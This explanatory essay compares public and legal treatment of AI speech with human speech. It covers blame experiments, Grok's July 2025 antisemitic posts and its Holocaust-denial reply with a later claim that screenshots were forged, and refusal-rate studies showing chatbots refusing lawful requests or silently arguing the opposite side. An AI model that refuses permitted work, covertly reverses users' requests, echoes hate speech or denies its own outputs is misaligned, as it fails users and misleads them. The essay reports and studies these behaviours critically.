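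The AI systems scored between 22 and 39 for agency on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 94 for an adult human. They scored between 5 and 17 for experience, and participants thought ChatGPT was about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. The researchers also asked how wrong it would be for each entity to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. These scores were higher and more varied. Tesla's self-driving car scored highest among the AI systems, at 55, about the same as a chimpanzee, and ChatGPT scored about the same as a cat. Every AI system scored below a corporation.

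People thus seem more willing to hold a car responsible than a chatbot, so the driving experiments may overstate how much people would blame a chatbot. Mind perception doesn't fully explain the ranking. Cicero, Meta's program for playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, scored highest for agency but relatively low for moral responsibility. People's answers probably also depend on the fact that a car can kill someone.

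Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested whether a more humanlike AI gets more blame. The first of the three studies was correlational. Its 180 participants read about AI systems that had done wrong, for instance by showing violent videos to children, and on average assigned about 40% of the responsibility to the programmer, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and 8% to the AI. Participants who rated the AI one point higher on a seven-point scale of perceived mind assigned it, on average, about four percentage points more of the responsibility and the company about three points less.

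The second study varied how much the AI seemed to have a mind. Half of its stories gave the AI a human biography. In one, the AI that decided the order of COVID-19 vaccinations was a tall 30-year-old who liked hiking and coffee, owned a dog and loved Star Wars. The 163 participants rated each party's fault separately, from 1 to 7, so they could blame one party more without blaming another less. The biography raised the AI's rating from 2.36 to 3.03. It didn't lower the company's rating, which was slightly higher with the biography (6.04) than without it (5.63), though that difference could be due to chance.

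For the third study, Joo went back to having participants, 101 this time, divide up 100% of the blame. Calling the AI Tony and describing him as a fun-loving guitarist raised the AI's share from 5.8% to 10.2% and cut the company's from 29.5% to 23.2%. Both effects were fairly small (about a third of a standard deviation) and were statistically significant by the usual standard only because Joo used a one-sided test, which is more lenient.

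The company's share of the blame therefore fell only when the total was fixed, which forced participants who gave more blame to the AI to give less to someone else. Joo describes the results as a first sign that companies could use AI as a scapegoat, but advises caution because they depended on how the question was asked. It seems more likely that people blame a humanlike chatbot somewhat more and still blame the company about as much. In all three studies, participants blamed the company far more than the AI.

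Two other findings seem to conflict, but the studies asked different questions. Hidalgo and colleagues found that people shifted responsibility from the designer of an offensive advertisement to the company when the designer was an AI instead of a human marketer. Bigman and colleagues found that people held a company less responsible when its algorithm discriminated than when a person did. Hidalgo and colleagues asked participants to compare the designer with the company, and few people will hold software more responsible than the company using it. Bigman and colleagues asked participants to judge the company itself. The results are compatible if people assign responsibility to the company when a machine does wrong but are less angry about the wrong than if a person had done it.

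A human appearance can also make people judge a machine less harshly. In the road dilemmas of *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, participants judged human drivers more leniently than autonomous vehicles, and the gap narrowed when the vehicle was more humanlike. This may be the same process that Joo observed. If people apply human standards to a humanlike machine, they will judge it more leniently in situations where they are lenient with humans, and more harshly where they are strict with humans.

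People say they want to punish AI, although few researchers have studied this. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) reviews experiments by Lima and colleagues in which participants wanted to punish an AI that had caused harm in war or medicine. They doubted that punishment would work as retribution or deterrence, and most would not grant the AI the property or independence it would need to have something to lose. Only the people and companies behind the AI can pay a fine. The participants may have wanted to express disapproval or to have the system corrected.

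### The few experiments on speech

Very few experiments attribute the same lie, insult, joke or hateful remark to both an AI and a person. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* notes that researchers have written a great deal about whether robots may deceive people but have done little empirical work on it. Some studies of blame include a machine's words but don't test the same words from a person. In one of Joo's stories, for example, a photo app labels pictures of Black people as gorillas, but no participant read about a person writing the same label.

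The closest thing to a direct test is a group of stories in Hidalgo and colleagues' book in which a company hires either a human or an AI to produce something, and the result offends people. Three of the stories are about shocking advertisements. In the others, a songwriter plagiarises lyrics, a comedian writes a television sketch about God and the devil performing a sex act, and an artist has actors crawl naked and urinate on stage. Comparing the AI with a hired professional is fairer than comparing it with an anonymous poster.

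Participants saw more intention in the human's work than in the AI's. But they did not judge the two very differently, except that they thought the human plagiarist was slightly worse than the AI. Their judgments of the sketch, which offended religion, did not differ much either. In related stories about national symbols, participants judged a human stadium announcer slightly more harshly than an algorithm for interrupting the anthem to report a badly parked car. They were also harder on a human cleaner than on a robot for wiping a bathroom floor with an old flag.

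These results are hard to reconcile with the low support for offensive AI content in the 33-country survey, perhaps because the questions differed. Survey respondents said what AI should be able to create, while participants in the experiments by Hidalgo and colleagues judged how wrong something was after it had happened. A person could find a blasphemous sketch equally offensive whether a human or an AI wrote it, and still see no reason to build a machine that writes one. Participants in the experiments also preferred replacing the AI with a human to replacing the human with an AI, even when they judged the work the same. But the book appeared in 2021, when AI comedy software was still largely imaginary, and people who now use chatbots every day might answer differently.

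The comedy sketch is also evidence against the idea that attributing intent generally explains the strictness. Participants thought the human comedian had acted more intentionally, but they condemned the AI about as much. Where differences in perceived intent did matter, as in Bigman and colleagues' hiring studies, they mostly made people more lenient towards the machine. That pattern suggests a racist joke should cause more outrage from a comedian than from a chatbot, because only the comedian seems capable of contempt.

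Intent could explain why people judge a chatbot more strictly than a person when the offence is accidental. If a person uses a word without knowing it is a slur, listeners can accept that they meant no harm. The crash experiments suggest people are less willing to excuse a machine, so a chatbot that makes the same mistake may get less sympathy. This doesn't explain most of what companies tell their chatbots to refuse. When a user asks for an insulting poem about a religion, the insult isn't accidental, and the clearest evidence of anyone's intent is the user's request.

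## Grok's antisemitic posts and the human posts beside them

On the social network X, users tag @grok in a post, often to ask whether a claim is true, and the chatbot Grok replies publicly under its own name. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owns X. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, where people had posted hundreds of thousands of similar ones, so readers can compare how the company treated the chatbot's posts and people's posts.

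### Sixteen hours in July

On Friday 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Around that weekend the company changed Grok's system prompt, its standing instructions to the chatbot. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, the new prompt instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. Musk had earlier accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" for saying that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016.

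The antisemitic posts drew wide attention on Tuesday 8 July. A troll account named Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in a Texas flood "future fascists". According to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), Grok wrote that people with surnames like Steinberg kept turning up in extreme left-wing activism, and added "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, Grok answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question." It wrote to another user that Hitler would "eliminate the threat through camps and worse". It also called itself MechaHitler, after a video-game character, and later wrote that this was "pure satire". Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust.

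At about 6 p.m. Eastern time, Grok described its earlier posts as an error. An hour later, its account announced that xAI was removing the posts and had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Grok had meanwhile stopped answering in text. It posted only images for a while, then stopped that too. xAI also deleted the instruction about politically incorrect claims.

The next day Musk blamed the users, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces xAI's apology, which came late on Friday 11 July and gave a different cause. An update to the code around Grok had brought back outdated instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and it was live for 16 hours. xAI said it ran ablations, which normally means removing parts one at a time to see what changes. It blamed three lines,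 which described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and instructed it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering and to "Reply to the post just like a human". The company said these lines had made Grok reinforce whatever users had already written in a thread, including hate speech.

The line that journalists had noticed in the published prompt is not among these three. The timing partly supports xAI's account, because the update came only hours before the worst posts. But Fortune (2025) dated the change to the published prompt to the same Monday, and nobody outside the company can repeat the ablations. xAI doesn't seem to have considered the published line very dangerous. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that the next model, Grok 4, was also allowed to make well-supported "politically incorrect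 statements", after xAI removed such permissions from Grok 3.

Musk then gave another explanation in a post of 12 July, quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). He said he had spent hours on the system prompt, but "too much garbage" was coming in from the underlying model. The explanations may all be partly right, since a few lines of instructions can make a model more likely to produce Nazi rhetoric it picked up in training, and users can then prompt it to do so.

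### What X did about people

The best figures on human posts come from two advocacy groups. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) campaigns against online hate and openly aims to raise the costs for platforms that spread it. The Jewish Council for Public Affairs (JCPA) coordinates Jewish community organisations in the United States. CCDH and JCPA studied English-language posts on X from February 2024 to January 2025. They searched for keyword combinations, such as words for Jews near words for control and money, and excluded reposts and quotations, leaving about 1.15 million posts. They then used the language model GPT-4o to sort these into six categories of antisemitism that X's rules appear to forbid, or into none.

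The model labelled 679,584 posts as antisemitic. These had at least 193 million views, but 63% of the posts had no view data, so the true figure is higher. Researchers checked a sample of 5,000 posts by hand and gave the model an accuracy score of 0.85 out of 1. Its most common mistake, in about 10% of the sample, was choosing the wrong category of antisemitism, which doesn't affect the total. In about 5% it labelled a post antisemitic when the researchers thought it fitted none of the six categories, and in about 4% it missed an antisemitic post. The total is therefore probably more reliable than the score suggests, at least for posts of the kind the search could find. The total excludes antisemitism in pictures, video and other languages.

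CCDH and JCPA then checked what had happened to the 100 most-viewed posts in each of three categories: claims that Jews control the world, claims that Jews are satanic, and Holocaust denial. They found "action of some kind" on 36 of the 300 posts, but X was not responsible for all of it.

| What had happened to the post | Number of posts | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited visibility | 21 | X |
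| Removal | 6 | X or the person who posted it |
| A visible Community Note (a correction written by users) | 4 | X's users |
| Deletion of the account | 3 | not stated |
| Suspension of the account | 2 | X |
| None of these | 264 | – |

X had clearly acted on 23 of the posts, or about 8%, and had removed six at most. This roughly matches its stated policy for people, "Freedom of Speech, not Freedom of Reach", under which X makes hateful posts harder to find but often leaves them up. Musk had also promised that Community Notes would immediately correct falsehoods like Holocaust denial, but only two of the 100 Holocaust denial posts had a note.

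The six removals probably understate how much X deletes. The researchers collected their data in February 2025 and checked the January posts again in March, so that every post had been up for at least a month. If X deleted a post within a day, as it did with many of Grok's, the study probably missed it. The study shows that X left up a great deal of antisemitism posted by people, but it doesn't measure how often X removed such posts quickly.

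The study also left out the human posts most like Grok's. Praise for Hitler's treatment of the Jews fell under violent speech, a category with 20,758 posts, and none of the 300 posts came from it. X claims a "zero tolerance approach" to violent speech, so it may have been stricter with those posts. And the study ended five months before Grok's posts. A better comparison would count how many of the human posts in the threads where users goaded Grok were still up a week later.

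### The company's own voice

Even with these reservations, X almost certainly treated Grok more strictly than an ordinary user. It deleted posts and stopped Grok's replies within a day, and promised to block hate speech before Grok could post it. X makes no such promise about people, whose posts it normally moderates only after they appear, if at all. After buying the site, Musk reinstated the accounts of avowed white supremacists.

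Grok is more comparable to an employee who runs a company's social media account than to an ordinary user. xAI owned the chatbot, put its brand on it and used the same account for official statements. If an employee had praised Hitler from such an account, the company would surely have deleted the posts and revoked the employee's access the same afternoon. By that comparison, the asymmetry mostly disappears, and if anything 16 hours looks slow.

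Silencing Grok was also easier. xAI could stop every reply at once, while the posts in the CCDH and JCPA study came from 159,055 accounts. But this only partly explains the difference, because X chose to leave much of this material up even where removing it would have taken little work. Ten of those accounts received 32% of all the likes, for just 675 posts, which X could have dealt with in an afternoon. X did take some action, and one of the ten, the broadcaster Stew Peters, lost his verified badge and his paid subscriptions in December 2024. Six of the ten still had the badge, which boosts the visibility of a user's replies.

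Scale explains the halt to Grok's replies better than it explains the deletion of its posts. While the faulty instructions were in effect, anyone could get another antisemitic post by asking for one, whereas no human poster answers every stranger who tags them. But a published post by Grok doesn't necessarily reach more people than one by a person. One of the human posts that CCDH and JCPA give as examples had 7.1 million views.

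Perceived authority doesn't explain much of the response to Grok's posts, though it is a plausible reason to worry about Grok in particular, since people use it to check facts. A chatbot that calls itself MechaHitler doesn't sound like a neutral expert, and xAI didn't mention in its apology that anyone had believed Grok. Intent doesn't explain much either. Grok had described the name as satire, an excuse people often use, and xAI ignored it.

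Corporate liability fits best as an explanation, since xAI was strict when Grok's posts embarrassed it. The company was about to launch Grok 4, and newspapers around the world were quoting Grok's praise of Hitler. A simpler explanation, that silencing a machine violates nobody's rights, also fits the speed of the shutdown. Hardly anyone defended Grok's freedom of speech, apart from some trolls who wanted MechaHitler back. But this doesn't explain why xAI had deliberately loosened Grok's instructions a few days earlier, or why it gave the next model a similar permission.

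The difference in treatment between Grok's posts and human posts also came mainly from X itself. Associated Press' *Musk's AI company scrubs posts after Grok chatbot makes comments praising Hitler* (2025) quotes the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that fights antisemitism, as calling Grok's output dangerous because it would encourage the antisemitism "already surging on X". The League, like CCDH and JCPA, was also objecting to the human posts.

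The apology appeared on Grok's account, but the "we" who apologised were the people at xAI. They apologised for a malfunction, as a carmaker would for faulty brakes, whereas a newspaper that had printed the same sentences would have had to retract them as its own. Yet they also said the instructions had led Grok to ignore its "core values". Grok then told users that old code had turned it into "an unwitting echo for extremist posts". That spreads the responsibility over the code, the chatbot and the X users it had echoed.

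xAI had looked for a cause outside the chatbot before. When users discovered in February 2025 that Grok had instructions to ignore sources accusing Musk of spreading misinformation, an xAI engineer blamed a colleague who had come from OpenAI. When Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in May, the company blamed an "unauthorized modification". In none of these cases did xAI treat Grok as a speaker who could be guilty of anything. The July explanation is also a little awkward for X. By the company's own account, Grok had instructions to reply like a human and match the tone of the thread, and in threads full of antisemites it wrote what they wrote. X then deleted from Grok the kind of post that it often leaves up when people write it.

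### Holocaust denial in France

French law restricts what people can say much more than X does. Holocaust denial is a crime in France for anyone, and in November 2025 Grok denied the Holocaust in a reply to a man whom French courts had already convicted of doing so. The Guardian's *French Authorities Investigate Alleged Holocaust Denial Posts on Elon Musk's Grok AI* (2025) reports that Grok described the gas chambers at Auschwitz as designed for disinfection against typhus. Grok attributed the accepted history to laws against "reassessment" and a cultural taboo. After the Auschwitz Museum objected, Grok acknowledged that the Holocaust was indisputable, but in at least one post it also claimed that screenshots of its first answer were forged.

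This time the reply stayed up for about three days and had more than a million views, so X treated it more like a human post than it had treated the July ones. Perhaps the company was slower to notice a single reply in French than many replies in English.

Three government ministers reported the reply to prosecutors, and two campaign groups, LDH (the French Human Rights League) and SOS Racisme, filed a criminal complaint. In their joint statement, *Contestation de crime contre l'humanité et négationnisme sur le réseau social X* (2025), the groups say they also alerted the police and the broadcasting regulator. LDH's president called the complaint "unusual" because it concerned statements by a chatbot. But her argument against Musk, that X failed to moderate obviously illegal content, would apply equally to a post by a person.

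The Paris prosecutors added the reply to an inquiry they had opened into X's algorithms in January 2025. The inquiry now covers much else, including the sexualised images of real people that Grok made in early 2026, which the law does not tolerate from people either. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* that police searched X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026, and that prosecutors summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews on 20 April. Neither attended. X called the allegations baseless and denied any wrongdoing, and Musk called the search a "political attack".

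On 6 May the Paris prosecutor's office (2026) handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, a step that comes before any decision on a trial. One of the suspected offences is denial of a crime against humanity "facilitated" by Grok. The word suggests that prosecutors see the chatbot as an instrument, but they would still have to show who used it. In their statement, they don't specify who is suspected of which offence, and Yaccarino had left X four months before the Auschwitz reply.

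The case was still unresolved in late summer. Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk*, reported on 28 August that a forthcoming book by Johanna Brousse, the head of the prosecutors' cybercrime section, called for Musk to face formal investigation, so the judges had presumably not yet agreed to it.

In one respect, French law may currently be more lenient about what a chatbot writes than about what a person writes. The Sénat's *Projet de loi de cohésion républicaine* (2026), a government bill of 9 July 2026, would make companies criminally liable for Holocaust denial and some other hate-speech offences, which implies that they can't be convicted of them under existing law. A person who writes that the gas chambers were for disinfection can be convicted as the author, but when a chatbot writes it, prosecutors have to find a person responsible for the words, and nobody at xAI may have seen them before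 they appeared. The bill would close part of this gap. It would also make it a crime for a host to leave up manifest Holocaust denial for more than 24 hours after an official request, whether a person or a program wrote it.

### Insults in Turkey and Poland

In July 2025 Grok also posted vulgar insults about Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother, and Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. The Ankara prosecutor asked for restrictions under Turkey's internet law, citing a threat to public order, and a criminal court approved them on 9 July. The Associated Press called the order a ban, while NPR wrote that Turkey had blocked some access to Grok.

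Insulting the president is also a crime for people in Turkey, so a Turk who posted the same words as Grok could have gone to prison. A prosecution punishes the person who wrote the insult, whereas restricting Grok also affects users who had nothing to do with it. But Turkey has done something similar over human writing, when it blocked all of Wikipedia from 2017 to 2020 because of certain articles.

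After Grok posted vulgar comments about Polish politicians, Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said he would report it to the European Commission, which could fine X. He spoke of a "higher level of hate speech, which is controlled by algorithms". The Commission enforces the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires large platforms to deal with illegal content and other risks, and those duties also cover posts by people. In November 2025, according to The Independent, the Commission described some of Grok's output as "appalling" and said it was in contact with X. The Commission's investigation of Grok was still a test of the law in December 2026, when *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) discussed it, but that paper focused on the sexualised images, not the insults.

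## What chatbots refuse to write that people may publish

X deleted Grok's posts after people had read them. Companies more often try to prevent offensive text by training chatbots to refuse certain requests. As a result, chatbots sometimes refuse to write legal text that a newspaper or social network would accept from a person. Companies set broad limits when chatbots became popular and have relaxed many of them since 2024.

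### From Tay to the usage policies of 2023

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot that talked to people on Twitter. Motherboard reported that in less than 24 hours Tay, an awkward attempt to appeal to teenagers, was posting racist tweets, including Holocaust denial and praise for Hitler. Microsoft took Tay offline, and that Friday its head of research, Peter Lee, wrote that the company was "deeply sorry" for the tweets (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

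Twitter let people post some of what Tay had written, including Holocaust denial, which it didn't ban until 2020. Its rules did forbid threats and attacks on people for their race or religion. Motherboard faulted Microsoft for missing how abusive Twitter's human users often were. As with Grok, though, an employee posting for the company would not have been allowed to write such things either.

*Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2024) compared the usage policies of six chatbots as they stood on 8 January 2024. All six restricted hate speech and misinformation in very broad terms. Google banned content that "promotes or encourages hatred". Inflection, which makes the chatbot Pi, banned content that "may spread misinformation" but didn't define misinformation. Cohere did define it, but its definition included false claims about government policies, which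 could lead a company to enforce the official version of events.

Facebook's rule for people was narrower than Google's. It banned direct attacks on people for characteristics such as religion or ethnicity, but not attacks on concepts or institutions. Facebook would therefore probably have removed "Catholics are too stupid to think for themselves" and left up "Catholicism is stupid". Google's rule was vague enough to cover both. Social networks had also become stricter over time. The hate-speech rules of eight large platforms protected an average of fewer than five characteristics in 2011 and 12 by 2020. Chatbot companies started with rules roughly as strict as the networks' had become, then went further.

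### Gemini's pictures and its answer about Modi

In February 2024 users found that Google's Gemini drew people of colour in historical scenes where the people had been white. Some commentators called the chatbot "woke", as Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt recount, while others saw a clumsy attempt to correct bias and serve customers around the world. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people.

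Artists had been portraying white historical figures as people of other races for years without having to stop. Since 2015 the musical *Hamilton* has cast mostly non-white actors as the founders of the United States. But its audiences know what to expect, whereas Gemini's users received images that differed from what they had asked for. An illustrator who changed a client's brief without mentioning it would also get complaints. Much of the anger was therefore about the product's failure to follow instructions, and only some of it was about what a machine may depict.

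A dispute in India the same month shows the double standard more clearly. When asked about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, Gemini answered that he had been "accused of implementing policies some experts characterized as fascist". The Indian government accused Google of breaking the law. According to Mchangama's article for FIRE, Google restricted Gemini's ability to give factual answers about Modi for much of 2024. Yet Gemini had only reported an accusation that Indian writers had made in print. The psychologist Ashis Nandy, for example, called Modi a fascist in the magazine *Seminar* in 2002. But Google was already nervous about politics before the dispute, and in December 2023 it had announced limits on the election questions its chatbot would answer before the American vote.

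### Looser rules in 2025

In its 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI committed to letting users explore controversial subjects. The primer *LLM Civic Discourse Convening* quotes OpenAI's position that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction" and contrasts it with Gemini's reluctance to discuss politicians at all. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced "safe completions", which train a model to answer as fully as is safe instead of refusing outright. Meta reported that its Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for an earlier version.

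The rules for people were loosening as well. In January 2025 Meta dropped restrictions on what Facebook and Instagram users could post about subjects such as immigration and gender. Because chatbots and people gained freedom at about the same time, the difference between their rules may have narrowed less than the chatbots' refusal rates suggest.

The written policies changed less than the chatbots did. The Future of Free Speech (2025) reviewed the policies of eight companies as of May and June 2025. Seven had rules on hate speech, but only Mistral listed exactly which groups its rule protected. OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba still banned misinformation or disinformation without defining it.

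The eighth company, xAI, had no rule against hate speech or disinformation. It warned only that its service might respond with coarse language, crude humour, sexual situations or violence. X, which xAI owns, has a rule against hateful conduct, so on paper the company was stricter with people who posted on its network than with people who asked its chatbot for the same text.

### Erotic writing

Publishers have long sold explicit fiction to adults. *Fifty Shades of Grey* was a supermarket bestseller, and X has formally allowed consensual adult content since 2024. OpenAI's 2025 rulebook barred explicit sex from ordinary stories, but in October that year its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised erotica for verified adults. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*, reports that Altman described the change as treating "adult users like adults". According to TechSpot's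 *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, he also insisted that it would not turn ChatGPT into a pornography generator.

OpenAI postponed ChatGPT's adult mode twice. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again* quotes a spokesperson who said that engineers had "higher priority" work and that the company still believed in the principle. In March 2026 OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely, a decision that The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes to opposition from staff, investors and advisors.

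Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) gives two more specific reasons. Investors were alarmed when Grok produced illegal sexual images of children and sexualised pictures of people who had not consented. OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages was also wrong more than 10% of the time.

The investors seem to fear for the brand. A publisher of romance novels wouldn't withdraw them because another company had distributed illegal photographs. The worry about age is more substantial, because ChatGPT has so many users that age checks that fail for even a small share of them would fail for a very large number of people, and some of those errors would let children in. But online bookshops and free fiction sites also do little to check ages. Grok has a "Spicy" mode, so what an adult can get a chatbot to write depends heavily on which company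 runs it.

### How often chatbots refuse

Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama also tested what the chatbots would write. In January 2024 they gave each one the same 28 prompts on lawful but disputed opinions, such as those about abortion, measures against systemic racism and whether Covid-19 leaked from a Chinese laboratory. Ten prompts asked for the arguments some people make for a view, and the other 18 asked for a Facebook post supporting one. The researchers excluded Cohere's chatbot because its answers were often confused. The remaining five refused 41% of the prompts.

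Mchangama's article for FIRE puts the number of prompts at 268. This is probably an error, because 28 prompts to each of six chatbots make 168, or 140 without Cohere's. The article also reports that the refusal rate fell to about 25% when the think tank repeated the test in 2025.

The refusals in 2024 were also lopsided. Four of the five chatbots would write a post in favour of letting transgender women compete in women's tournaments, but none would write one against it. In a Gallup poll the year before, 69% of Americans said transgender athletes should compete only on teams that match their birth gender. The researchers thought people could publish most, if not all, of the requested posts without breaking Facebook's rules. OpenAI's own tool for detecting policy violations flagged only one of the 28 prompts, while ChatGPT refused eight.

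The Future of Free Speech ran a larger test between 26 August and 10 September 2025, giving 64 prompts to each of eight models. The models refused about 17% of the 512 prompts. Refusal rates fell for all three companies included in both tests, from 64% to 27% for Anthropic, from 54% to 9% for Google and from 29% to 20% for OpenAI. The prompts and model versions differed between the tests, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but refusals almost certainly became less common.

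*Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools* (Greene and Shapiro, 2025), a chapter of the same report, seems at first to contradict these results. The two Princeton University researchers tested four models and found no outright refusals. They drew 50 headlines at random from 30 news sources popular in the United States, rather than choosing controversial subjects by hand, and had AI models turn them into 264 questions of opinion. Each of the four models was asked to answer every question with a yes and with a no, and to write a social media post for each side, which made 1,056 texts per model. Another AI model judged which side each text took.

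The models usually answered the questions as instructed, but often wrote posts arguing the opposite of what was requested. When asked for a post arguing "no", OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3 each argued "yes" 22% of the time, compared with 6% for Grok and 3% for Gemini. Asked for a post against public funding for broadcasters, DeepSeek called public broadcasting "a lifeline for education and culture".

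The two studies differ in their topics and in what they count as a refusal. A random headline can lead to a question as harmless as whether to hold festivals for Caribbean American Heritage Month, which no company would forbid. When a model argued the opposite of what the user wanted, The Future of Free Speech counted that as a refusal, while Greene and Shapiro recorded it separately as "soft moderation". If such posts count as failures in both studies, the results look less contradictory.

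| Company | Posts on hand-picked disputes that the model refused or reversed | Posts on subjects from headlines that the model reversed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32% (GPT-5) | about 17% (GPT-4o) |
| DeepSeek | 20% (V3.1) | about 18% (V3) |
| Google | 15% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | about 3% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| xAI | 0% (Grok 4) | about 4% (Grok 4) |

Greene and Shapiro treat reversals as a sign that company policies restrict expression, and some surely are. DeepSeek turned a requested post about China destabilising the Middle East into a defence of China's respect for international law. But GPT-4o also reversed posts claiming that drug arrests in Bali would affect tourism, and it is hard to imagine a policy against that. The instructions were fairly complicated, and the AI judge agreed with human reviewers only 89% of the time, so part of the 22% is probably error. A reversal is in one way worse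 for the user than a refusal, because the user gets no notice that the request wasn't followed.

### Criticism of kings and presidents

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts on its social networks, published the most detailed evidence on political criticism in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Meta funds the board through a trust but had no part in the research. In March 2026, researchers sent requests to ten models from six companies and collected 13,524 responses. They compared five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

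Two of the seven requests were for critical material, either a protest flyer or a satirical limerick. The targets were a named leader, an office such as "the King", a ruling institution and the government as a whole. The researchers made every request five times and counted a flattering or neutral text as a refusal. On average the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones, though the rates differed widely between models.

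| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote flyers against both Donald Trump and King Charles III in all five attempts for each. It refused every request for a flyer against Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand or Saudi Arabia's crown prince, also in five attempts each. When it declined to criticise Turkey's president, it wrote that its rule applied to any political figure "regardless of country", although it also wrote the flyers against Trump. The Oversight Board warns that a model's explanation for a refusal is not reliable.

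The Board's example of the harm is a group in Brisbane that wants a flyer for a protest about events in China or Saudi Arabia. Australians are free to print such a flyer, and the researchers sent their requests from an Australian internet address. But the request began with a statement that there was a protest in the country concerned. A model could reasonably have inferred that the user might be in Riyadh and at risk of prison, and a human friend might hesitate too. The models refused flyers more often than limericks, which involved no protest, so concern for the user's safety may account for part of the gap.

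Three other requests asked for a yes-or-no opinion, for instance on whether there were good reasons to join a protest. The models refused 41% of these for both groups of places. When they answered, they were more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive places. The model's reasoning mentioned risk for 57% of the 232 answers advising against protest in restrictive places, compared with 12% of the 145 that did so for permissive places. The final two requests concerned violence against the authorities, and the models refused more than 90% of them wherever the authorities were.

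### Brand, law and government pressure

Companies' fear of damaging their brands explains much of this history. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt think companies want to avoid association with controversial content, and that a company with customers worldwide may avoid anything that offends people in any region. The same fear can also make a company more permissive. In 2023 critics said ChatGPT wrote a poem praising Joe Biden but refused to write one praising Trump, and the dispute over Gemini's pictures followed a year later. By then a refusal could embarrass a company as much as an offensive answer, which probably helped reduce refusals.

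Perceived authority explains only some of the pattern. If companies were mainly worried about it, their chatbots should be more cautious when they explain an argument themselves than when they draft a post for the user to sign. In both of the think tank's tests, they were more cautious about the posts. In 2024 Claude explained all ten arguments and refused all 18 Facebook posts. Perceived authority is a better explanation for why some models nearly always declined the Oversight Board's questions about opinions, which require the chatbot to take a side in its own voice.

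Law can't directly explain most refusals in democracies, because the researchers chose requests that were legal there. It explains much more in China, where services for the public must uphold "core socialist values". DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models were the only ones in the 2025 test that refused to explain an argument, and all those refusals concerned subjects sensitive in China, such as Taiwan or the Tiananmen massacre. Chinese law also restricts what people say, and by February 2020 the authorities had opened 5,511 criminal investigations into people who had shared information about the Covid-19 outbreak. Inside China there may be little difference between the standards for chatbots and for people, since a person who posted the forbidden answer would also be in trouble. Users elsewhere are worse off with these models, because the restrictions can still apply in countries where the same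 words are legal.

The Oversight Board could not determine why the other companies' models treated restrictive governments more gently. It seems more plausible that the models learned from their training data to treat certain countries as delicate subjects than that the companies were mainly trying to obey foreign laws. Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of the requests about restrictive places and Gemini 3 Flash refused none, though both belong to Google and carry the same legal and commercial risks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, where criticism is free, and 7.5% of those about the other permissive places.

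Governments can shape chatbots' training data without contacting any company. *Meta Oversight Board study* (Tang, 2026) describes research published in *Nature* in May 2026 on models trained on text from countries where the state influences the media. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it said that China is not generally considered one. When they asked in Chinese, it said the answer depends on how one defines democracy. The researchers found no evidence that any government had set out to influence chatbots, but they expected some to try.

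The United States has openly pressured AI developers. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which cites Gemini's historical pictures as an example of the problem without naming Google. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that meet its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

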